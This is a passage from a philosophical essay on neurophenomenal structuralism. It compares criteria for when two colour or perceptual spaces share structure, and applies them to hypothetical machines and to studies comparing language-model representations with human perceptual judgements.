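Even if someone found a mapping that preserved all the right relations between colour experience and activity in V4, Kleiner doubts that it would explain why colours look as they do. A structure-preserving mapping pairs points with points, and we can check that it preserves structure only if we already have both structures. So we are assuming the structure of experience, not deriving it. Most accounts of explanation also require information about what would have happened if things had been different, and a mapping between two fixed structures contains none. Kleiner compares the brain to the code of a computer game, which determines the scene on the screen without sharing the scene's structure. He adds that if experience and its physical basis had to share their structure, integrated information theory would be false, because its algorithm does not preserve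 the structure of the physical system.

The objection matters less for some uses of the mapping than others. Fink and colleagues use their constraint to rule out brain areas, which does not require an explanation of colour experience. But anyone who wants to predict experiences needs more than a pairing, and *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* accordingly requires that neural structure ground phenomenal structure. A structuralist could propose a general rule, for example that two colours look different to the degree that their activity patterns in V4 are far apart. Unlike a mere pairing, this rule implies that if an injury moved the patterns for red and green closer together, the two colours would look more alike.

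Kob gives reasons to think that neural similarities are more than a by-product. In one set of experiments, participants looked for a picture from one category among masking pictures from another. They took longer to detect cars among houses than faces among houses, and similarities between activity patterns in the visual cortex accounted for such differences in response time. What is peculiar to one person's neural similarities also explains peculiarities in that person's behaviour. Finally, image-recognition networks and human brains arrive at similar structures for faces. The neuroscientist Rafael Malach compares this to the wings of flies and aeroplanes, whose resemblance suggests that wings are essential for flying.

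These findings support only a link between neural similarity and behaviour, which is a weaker claim than the proposed rule. Kob himself notes that different mechanisms can produce the same similarity structure. The rule also requires choosing a measure of neural distance, and duplicating neurons can change the measured distance without changing what the system does. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* stresses how a system uses its activity. That use could help to select a measure, but the explanation would then be partly functional.

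The rule's predictions also depend on the criterion. If experience includes only order, moving the patterns for red and green closer together changes experience only when some pair changes rank. If it includes degree, every such movement should change experience, however slightly.

### Evidence for felt degrees

It is hard to show that people experience degrees of likeness as well as an order, because numbers in the data can come from the method. Response times are measured in milliseconds even if felt likeness has no amounts. Ratings depend on introspection and context, and, as Kob notes, people can rate a as more like b than b is like a, whereas a distance must be the same in both directions. If that asymmetry were part of experience itself, there could be degrees of likeness that were not distances.

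Colour is also a poor test of whether people experience degrees or only order. Someone who correctly judges that orange is 40 per cent of the way from red to yellow may experience degrees, or may have worked out the proportion from the order of the many shades in between. But order nearly fixes proportions in a continuous three-dimensional space, so it makes little difference there which of these is true.

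A better subject would be someone with a new sensory implant that produced only four distinct, unfamiliar sensations. With four qualities, a ranking of the differences leaves their relative sizes largely open, as we saw when S could move from (3, 3) to (3, 300) without changing the ranking. The experimenter could ask how many times larger one difference is than another, and separately ask the person to draw lines whose lengths match the differences. Evenly spaced answers would prove little, because someone who felt only the ranking might space the differences evenly in both tasks. But if both methods put the fourth sensation nine times as far from the others as they are from each other, and did so again weeks later, when the person had forgotten the earlier answers, the ranking alone could not explain the agreement. The best explanation would be that the person feels how large the differences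 are.

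## How verdicts on machine experience change with the criterion

Five hypothetical machines respond to colours. Each has an internal colour space copied from the human one, with a single change that leaves its dimension the same. We pair each colour in a machine's space with the human colour that the same light produces, and ask whether the two spaces have the same structure.

| Machine's colour space | Isometry | Scale | Linear | Rank order | Topology |
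|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All distances tripled | different | same | same | same | same |
| One axis stretched | different | different | same | different | same |
| Distances distorted, order kept | different | different | different | same | same |
| Smoothly bent | different | different | different | different | same |
| Hue loop cut open | different | different | different | different | different |

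Any two of the criteria disagree about at least one machine. We can infer what a machine's experience is like from a verdict only if structuralism is true and the machine has experience at all. A colour-matching instrument in a paint shop stores the CIELAB coordinates of every sample, so its records match that colour space by all five criteria. Few people would conclude that the instrument sees colours. If it does, and if structuralism is true, colours look roughly the same to it as they do to us.

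### Why the verdicts flip

The verdict on the tripled machine depends on whether experience has an absolute unit of difference. If it has, red and green contrast three times as strongly for the machine as for us. If it hasn't, the machine's colours look exactly like ours. (This assumes that the region representing each colour has tripled in width too. Otherwise the machine has finer shades than we do, and similarity up to scale also counts it as different.)

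Suppose the stretched machine has a red–green axis three times as long as ours. For us, a neutral grey might be one unit from a pinkish grey and two units from a yellowish grey. For the machine these distances are three and two, so the neutral grey is more like the yellowish grey than the pinkish one. The machine's structure therefore differs from ours by the rank-order criterion and by both distance criteria. It is still the same by the linear criterion, because a colour halfway between two others stays halfway between them, and because later stages could undo the stretch by adjusting their weights.

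The order-keeping machine ranks the differences between colours by size as we do, but the proportions between those differences are not the same as ours. Such a machine must have few colours, because in a solid space with as many colours as ours, the order of the differences nearly fixes their proportions. The third row of the table therefore describes a machine with perhaps a dozen colours, compared with the same dozen human colours. The topological verdict of "same" in that row means little, since any two sets of a dozen separate points are topologically alike.

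Suppose the bend brings red and green so close together that they look almost alike to the bent machine. The machine still has the same colours as we do, in the same order of transitions, which is all the topological criterion requires for sameness of structure.

All five criteria agree about the cut machine only if we compare hues alone. Once we add the greys in the middle, the cut colour space resembles a round cake with a narrow slice missing. That is still a solid without holes, so some continuous one-to-one mapping connects it with the whole cake. But no such mapping can pair the colours that the same light produces in us and in the machine, because two purples on either side of the cut are neighbours for us and not for the machine. A researcher who uses the lights to pair the colours will therefore judge the structures different, while an ontic structuralist who relies on topology and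 wants relations alone to settle the pairing has to judge them the same.

### Four perceptual domains in language models

Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, compared the internal representations of language models with human judgements of colour, pitch, emotion and taste. They used four open-weight models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-7B and Qwen-3-4B).

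The models received only text. For colours, each prompt began "The description of the color given as" and ended with a hexadecimal code, such as #9B081A for a dark red. Other prompts mentioned a musical tone of so many hertz, a taste on the tongue, or a person feeling some emotion. For each prompt, Singh and Chopra recorded the activity at the last token, the final piece of text that the model processes, in every layer. They trained nothing on top of the models. They then computed the cosine distance between every two activity patterns h₁ and h₂:

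d = 1 − (h₁ · h₂) / (‖h₁‖ ‖h₂‖)

Cosine distance depends only on the directions of the patterns, so it would not reflect saturation if a model encoded it by the strength of its activity. Shifting all the patterns together can change the distance a great deal. The patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1 apart, but adding 3 to every entry gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which are only 0.04 apart. Such shifts don't affect any of the five criteria when we apply them to the activity itself, so here we are applying them only to its directions.

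Singh and Chopra took most of their human data from *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), which compiled data on 14 colours, 25 tones and 10 flavours. For emotions, they used a database of people's ratings of words for pleasantness, arousal and dominance.

They compared the human and model distances using two scores. The first is Spearman's correlation between the full tables of distances, which tests rank order. For the second, they used multidimensional scaling to reduce each table to a two-dimensional map, rotated or reflected the model's map to fit the human one, and subtracted half the remaining squared misfit from 1. If both maps have unit size, this score equals the cosine of the Procrustes angle, so the four qualities P, Q, R and S and their stretched version would score 0.93.

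In most cases, the match with human judgements was weak in the early layers, rose to a peak and then declined. Where its match peaked, Llama-3-8B arranged the colours in a clear ring. In Qwen-3-4B, the colour match recovered briefly in the deeper layers before falling again. The match for emotion stayed fairly stable through the later layers. A structuralist who thinks that a layer's geometry fixes experience must therefore decide which layer counts. The model's colour experiences, if it has any, might resemble ours if a middle layer counts, but probably don't if the last one does.

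The colour codes also help the models a good deal, because they specify the amounts of red, green and blue, which already determine much about which colours are alike. The ring may come partly from arithmetic on the input. But it is not clear in the early layers, so the models must do at least some processing to produce it.

For pitch, the verdict depends on the criterion. Singh and Chopra's two-dimensional maps show the tones along a smooth arc. In Marjieh and colleagues' human data, tones an octave (12 semitones) apart sound more alike than the general decline in similarity with distance would predict. The helix that psychologists often use for pitch captures this similarity. An arc and a helix are topologically the same, but their rank orders of similarity differ, because on a gentle arc similarity always falls as tones move apart.

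### The gap in taste

For taste, the maps matched well at the best layers, but the rank correlations were lower than for the other domains and varied erratically from layer to layer. This looks odd because two spaces that are the same up to scale must also have the same rank order, so a system that does well on the stricter criterion should not do badly on the looser one.

The two scores differ partly because the rank correlation uses the full distances, whereas the Procrustes score uses maps reduced to two dimensions. Suppose people and a model agree on two dimensions of taste, and each also has a third dimension, with slightly less variance, that is unrelated to the other's. Maps that keep only the two directions of greatest variance drop the third dimension and match perfectly. Yet if all the values are normally distributed, the full squared distances correlate at only about two-thirds.

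The scores also have different baselines. Two unrelated sets of ten random points in a plane get a Procrustes score of about 0.4 on average, because rotating one set can usually make it partly fit the other. Their expected rank correlation is zero. With only ten flavours, this difference may explain some of the gap between the scores.

The human data on taste bring a further complication. They record how often people mistook one flavour for another, and Marjieh and colleagues turned these frequencies into similarities:

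s(x, y) = √( p(y|x) · p(x|y) / ( p(x|x) · p(y|y) ) )

Here p(y|x) is the share of trials on which people who tasted x called it y. If people never confuse quinine with sugar or with salt, both pairs get a similarity of zero, and we can't tell which pair is more alike. Confusions also measure discriminability, which is not the same as felt likeness.

So we cannot conclude from the gap that taste in these models preserves distances better than order. To separate the effect of the criterion from that of the dimension reduction, one would compute both scores on the full distances and both on the maps. The choice of cosine distance also affects the maps. For three patterns at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the cosine distance between the outer two is three times that between neighbours, while the angle is twice as large. The order is the same with either measure, so the rank correlation doesn't change,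 but the proportions on the map may.

Singh and Chopra warn readers not to infer human-like perception from a geometric match, which they treat "only as evidence of structurally similar representational organization". An ontic structuralist must take such evidence seriously, since on that view similar experience requires only similar structure. The warning is still right, because the study doesn't show that structuralism is true or that the models experience anything.

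### Earlier work on colour words

Researchers had applied different criteria to colour in language models several years earlier. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which were trained only on text. They placed common English colour terms in template sentences such as "the skirt is red", averaged the models' activity for each term, and compared the results with CIELAB by two methods.

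One method tested rank order, although Abdou and colleagues describe it as a measure of topological alignment. For 18 colour terms, Kendall's correlation between the similarities in BERT and those in CIELAB was at most 0.24. Without ties, if we ask which of two pairs of colours is more similar, the answer would be the same in BERT and CIELAB about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for unrelated systems.

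The other method fitted a linear map from BERT's activity to the CIELAB coordinates of 330 colour chips. To guard against maps that would fit anything, Abdou and colleagues subtracted the variance explained when they shuffled the chips. The remainder was as high as 0.76. BERT therefore seems to have learned much more about colour by the linear criterion than by rank order.

But the linear score may depend heavily on how people named the chips. Each chip's pattern is an average of the patterns for the terms that 51 people used for it, weighted by how many used each term. If the patterns for the 18 terms are linearly independent, a linear map can send them to any 18 points in colour space, even if the patterns are random. The same map then places each chip at the average of the points for its terms, with the weights set by people's naming. Shuffling the chips also breaks their link to the names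 people gave them, so it does not correct for this. Counts of the words next to each colour term, without any neural network, scored between 0.70 and 0.72, which fits this explanation.

Marjieh and colleagues looked at outputs instead of activity. They showed GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 three human ratings as examples, then asked them to rate the similarity of two stimuli from 0 to 1. The best Pearson correlations with human data were 0.89 for colour, 0.92 for pitch and 0.54 for taste. A Pearson correlation stays the same if we multiply all the ratings by a positive number or add a constant to them. A perfect score would therefore require the ratings to match in more than rank order, but would not require them to match up to scale, because adding a constant changes the ratios between ratings.

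Such ratings are poor evidence about a model's inner structure, since the model could have learned them from text. Marjieh and colleagues draw the more modest conclusion that the ratings put a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains.

### When neighbours agree and distances do not

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. If the hypothesis is true, and if such networks have experiences whose structure is determined by their representations, their experiences should also become more alike. But whether the networks converge depends on the measure of similarity.

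*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which has the subtitle "An Aristotelian View", compares 204 pairs of one vision model and one language model on 1,024 images with captions. Larger models can get higher scores by chance, because they have more units and more layers to choose from. The researchers therefore shuffled the captions many times, took the best score over all pairs of layers each time, and set a threshold c that chance rarely exceeds. They then rescaled each real score s:

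calibrated score = (s − c) / (1 − c), or zero if s is below c

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, for example. The researchers then asked how closely each score follows the language model's capability:

| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

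They conclude that capable models converge on which items are close to which, and that there is little evidence that they converge on distances.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* objects that this comparison changes two things at once, since the neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. Its authors added a global measure without distances. They linked all the items in each model by a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects everything, and counted the links that two models share. This score also rose with capability. They then weighted each shared link by how well the two models agreed on its length:

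weight = exp( −|ln(d_X / d_Y)| / τ )

A smaller τ makes the test stricter. At τ = 1 the neighbour score kept 85.6 per cent of its original value and the tree score 83.0 per cent, but at τ = 0.01 they kept only 5.8 and 5.5 per cent. This drop is expected because at τ = 0.01 a link whose lengths differ by 5 per cent loses over 99 per cent of its weight. More importantly, the scores also rose less steeply with capability as the test became stricter.

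Even agreement on neighbours may hold only for broad categories. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared the ten nearest neighbours of each item in a vision model and a language model as the number of candidates grew. The models shared 13.5 per cent of these neighbours with 1,024 candidates, but only 0.8 per cent with 15 million. A large collection contains many pictures of cars, so the vision model can match a car to another in the same pose while the language model matches its caption to one about the same make. Agreement was stable when the number of neighbours was set at 1 per cent of the collection. Koepke and colleagues infer that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently.

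Two systems could agree that crimson belongs with the reds but disagree about whether it is closer to scarlet or to cherry. The rank-order criterion includes every comparison, so a disagreement about such details is enough for a verdict of "different".

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain much of the conflict by ordering the criteria by strength. Exact distances determine distances up to scale, which determine the order of all distances. That order determines how the other items rank by distance from each item, and these rankings determine the sets of nearest neighbours. Two models can therefore agree on a weaker criterion and disagree on a stronger one. Invertible linear maps have no place in this order because they can change the neighbours. The order of all distances also determines the spanning tree, but the tree and the neighbour sets do not determine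 each other. In practice they overlap a good deal, because about 88 per cent of the tree links that the models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour.

Shi and colleagues also doubt that calibration has refuted global convergence. The chance level of CKA grows with the number of directions in which a layer's activity varies, so taking the best score over layers and then calibrating can reverse a trend. In the LLaMA-1 models, the rank correlation between CKA and model size went from 0.68 to −0.85, but with only three sizes. When they compared layers chosen in advance and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families of language models. It is therefore still unclear whether distances converge.

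### Stretched and order-keeping machines in practice

Two of the imagined machines have counterparts in training. Shi and colleagues studied linear autoencoders, simple networks that learn to reproduce their input through a linear layer. Training can end in many equally good solutions, related by invertible linear maps, as with the stretched machine. When Shi and colleagues trained these networks by ordinary gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed closely enough on neighbours, on distances or on CKA, however many examples the networks saw. Adding weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, made the runs agree reliably once they had at least 4,096 examples. The penalty can change what such a network would experience by the other criteria that use distances, but not by the linear criterion.

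The order-keeping machine appears when two networks learn the same relations from different training objectives. Shi and colleagues analyse two contrastive objectives, which teach a network to place related items close together. In an idealised model with a finite set of items, one network learns squared distances D and the other learns

2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

where t is a constant called the temperature. At t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73. The larger one is still larger, but it is now only 1.37 times the smaller. In simulations with about 17 billion examples, the two networks agreed on the complete order of distances among eight test items in 94 of 96 pairs of runs, and more data did not remove the difference in proportions.

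These results hold for very simple models, and several of their predictions failed when Shi and colleagues trained ordinary image networks. The pretrained vision and language models do not resemble the order-keeping machine either. If they did, an order-preserving curve should have converted one model's distances into the other's. But allowing any such curve instead of a straight line explained at most about 0.1 per cent more of the mismatch. The models' distances therefore differ in order as well as proportion, so loosening the criterion from scale to rank order would not make their structures the same.

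### The same geometry with a different use

All of these studies measure how similar two geometries are. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the apparent convergence of models may be partly spurious, and suggests that the Platonic hypothesis needs an analysis of what representations do in a task. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* makes a similar case about brains and experience. It argues that a structure in the brain can underlie the structure of experience only if it meets four requirements:

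1. Changes in the structure affect later processing.
2. They do so systematically, so that small changes have small effects and large changes have large ones.
3. Later processing uses the relations among the activity patterns, and not just each pattern separately.
4. The wider system determines what the dimensions of the space stand for.

A winner-takes-all readout violates the third requirement. Suppose three neurons respond most strongly to red, orange and blue. A red light produces the activity (1, 0.7, 0.1), an orange light (0.7, 1, 0.2) and a blue light (0.1, 0.2, 1). Red is 0.44 from orange and 1.37 from blue. If the next stage keeps only the strongest signal, the patterns become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and every colour is 1.41 from every other. The first stage contains a good colour space, but no later stage carries the information that red is more like orange than like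 blue. Researchers have proposed such a readout for human colour vision, so the problem also affects the case for V4.

Two machines could therefore have isometric colour layers, and so pass all five criteria, even if only one of them uses the similarities between colours. If use matters to experience, the two machines can get different verdicts even though their colour layers have the same geometry.

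The fourth requirement concerns spaces that match but belong to different domains. Colour has a red–green and a blue–yellow dimension, and emotion has one dimension from unpleasant to pleasant and another from calm to excited. Both can be flat spaces of the same shape. Singh and Chopra found human-like maps of both inside language models. They know which map is which because they wrote the prompts, but we could not work it out from the maps without labels. A structuralist must say either that the two experiences would be alike if the maps were, or that the links from each map to the rest of the system are also part of the structure.

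It is also unclear what the map represents in a model trained only on text. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2025) offers two deflationary explanations of the colour results of Abdou and colleagues. The match could be a coincidence, or the model's activity could mirror patterns in word use, which in turn mirror the colours. He argues that a match gives a model's states content about the world only if the model exploits the match in a way that explains its success at some task. He thinks language models may meet this condition.

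If relations among a system's states fix phenomenal character, it makes no difference to that character whether the states represent colours or colour words. An ontic structuralist whose only criterion is geometry must then accept that a good enough model of how people use colour words would see colours if it had experience. One way to avoid this is to require that the system also use its states in the right way, but that makes the theory partly functionalist.

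The argument from computational context also has two weaknesses. It starts from the fact that we learn about the structure of experience through reports, which would be useless as evidence if the relevant brain activity did not shape them in a structure-preserving way. That gives scientists a good reason to study structures that the brain uses, but it doesn't show that an unused structure makes no difference to experience. The argument also assumes that similarity reports normally reflect experience, which we can't assume for a language model trained on millions of human reports.

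We could still test whether a model uses its colour geometry. At the layer that best matches human judgements, we could move the pattern for orange towards the pattern for blue in small steps, asking the model to compare colours after each one. If its answers shifted gradually in the same direction, later layers would be using the relations between colours. If the answers stayed the same until orange suddenly became blue, the readout would be closer to winner-takes-all.

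### Verdicts that hold under every criterion

An isometry belongs to all five invariance classes, so two isometric spaces have the same structure under every criterion. If two continuous spaces differ in topology, their structures differ under every criterion. A difference in dimension is the safest example. If a machine saw only a line of greys from black to white, its visual experience would differ in structure from ours under all five criteria, however we paired its greys with our colours. The verdict on the cut machine is nearly as safe, but it holds only if we leave out the greys or use the lights to fix the pairing.

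We can also fairly safely judge the tripled machine to be the same. If the widths of its colours have tripled too, exact isometry is the only criterion by which it is different. We can't give a verdict on the stretched, order-keeping and bent machines until we choose a criterion.

The evidence on existing models supports mostly negative verdicts, and only under some criteria. If items have different nearest neighbours in two models, the distances between items don't match in order, and therefore don't match up to scale or exactly. So the vision and language models that Koepke and colleagues tested would differ in experience under three of the five criteria. The linear criterion might still count them as the same, and 15 million items would be enough for a serious test of this because they far outnumber the units in a layer. The topological criterion cannot distinguish any two finite samples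 of the same size.

The table left out the difference in dimension between a language model and human colour space. Fourteen colours in a layer of several thousand units can spread out in up to 13 directions, while human colour space has three. If the colours spread out in more than three, no isometry, similarity transformation or invertible linear map can connect the two arrangements. Only the rank order of the distances between colours could match exactly, and in the models that Singh and Chopra tested it matched imperfectly.

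More colours would allow a better test. There are about 16.8 million hexadecimal colour codes, so an experimenter could give a model a series of codes that goes around the hue loop in steps too small for people to see. The model's activity might still jump between neighbouring codes, because they are different strings however close their colours are. A large jump at one point, with small steps everywhere else, would suggest that the model's hue loop has a cut in it.
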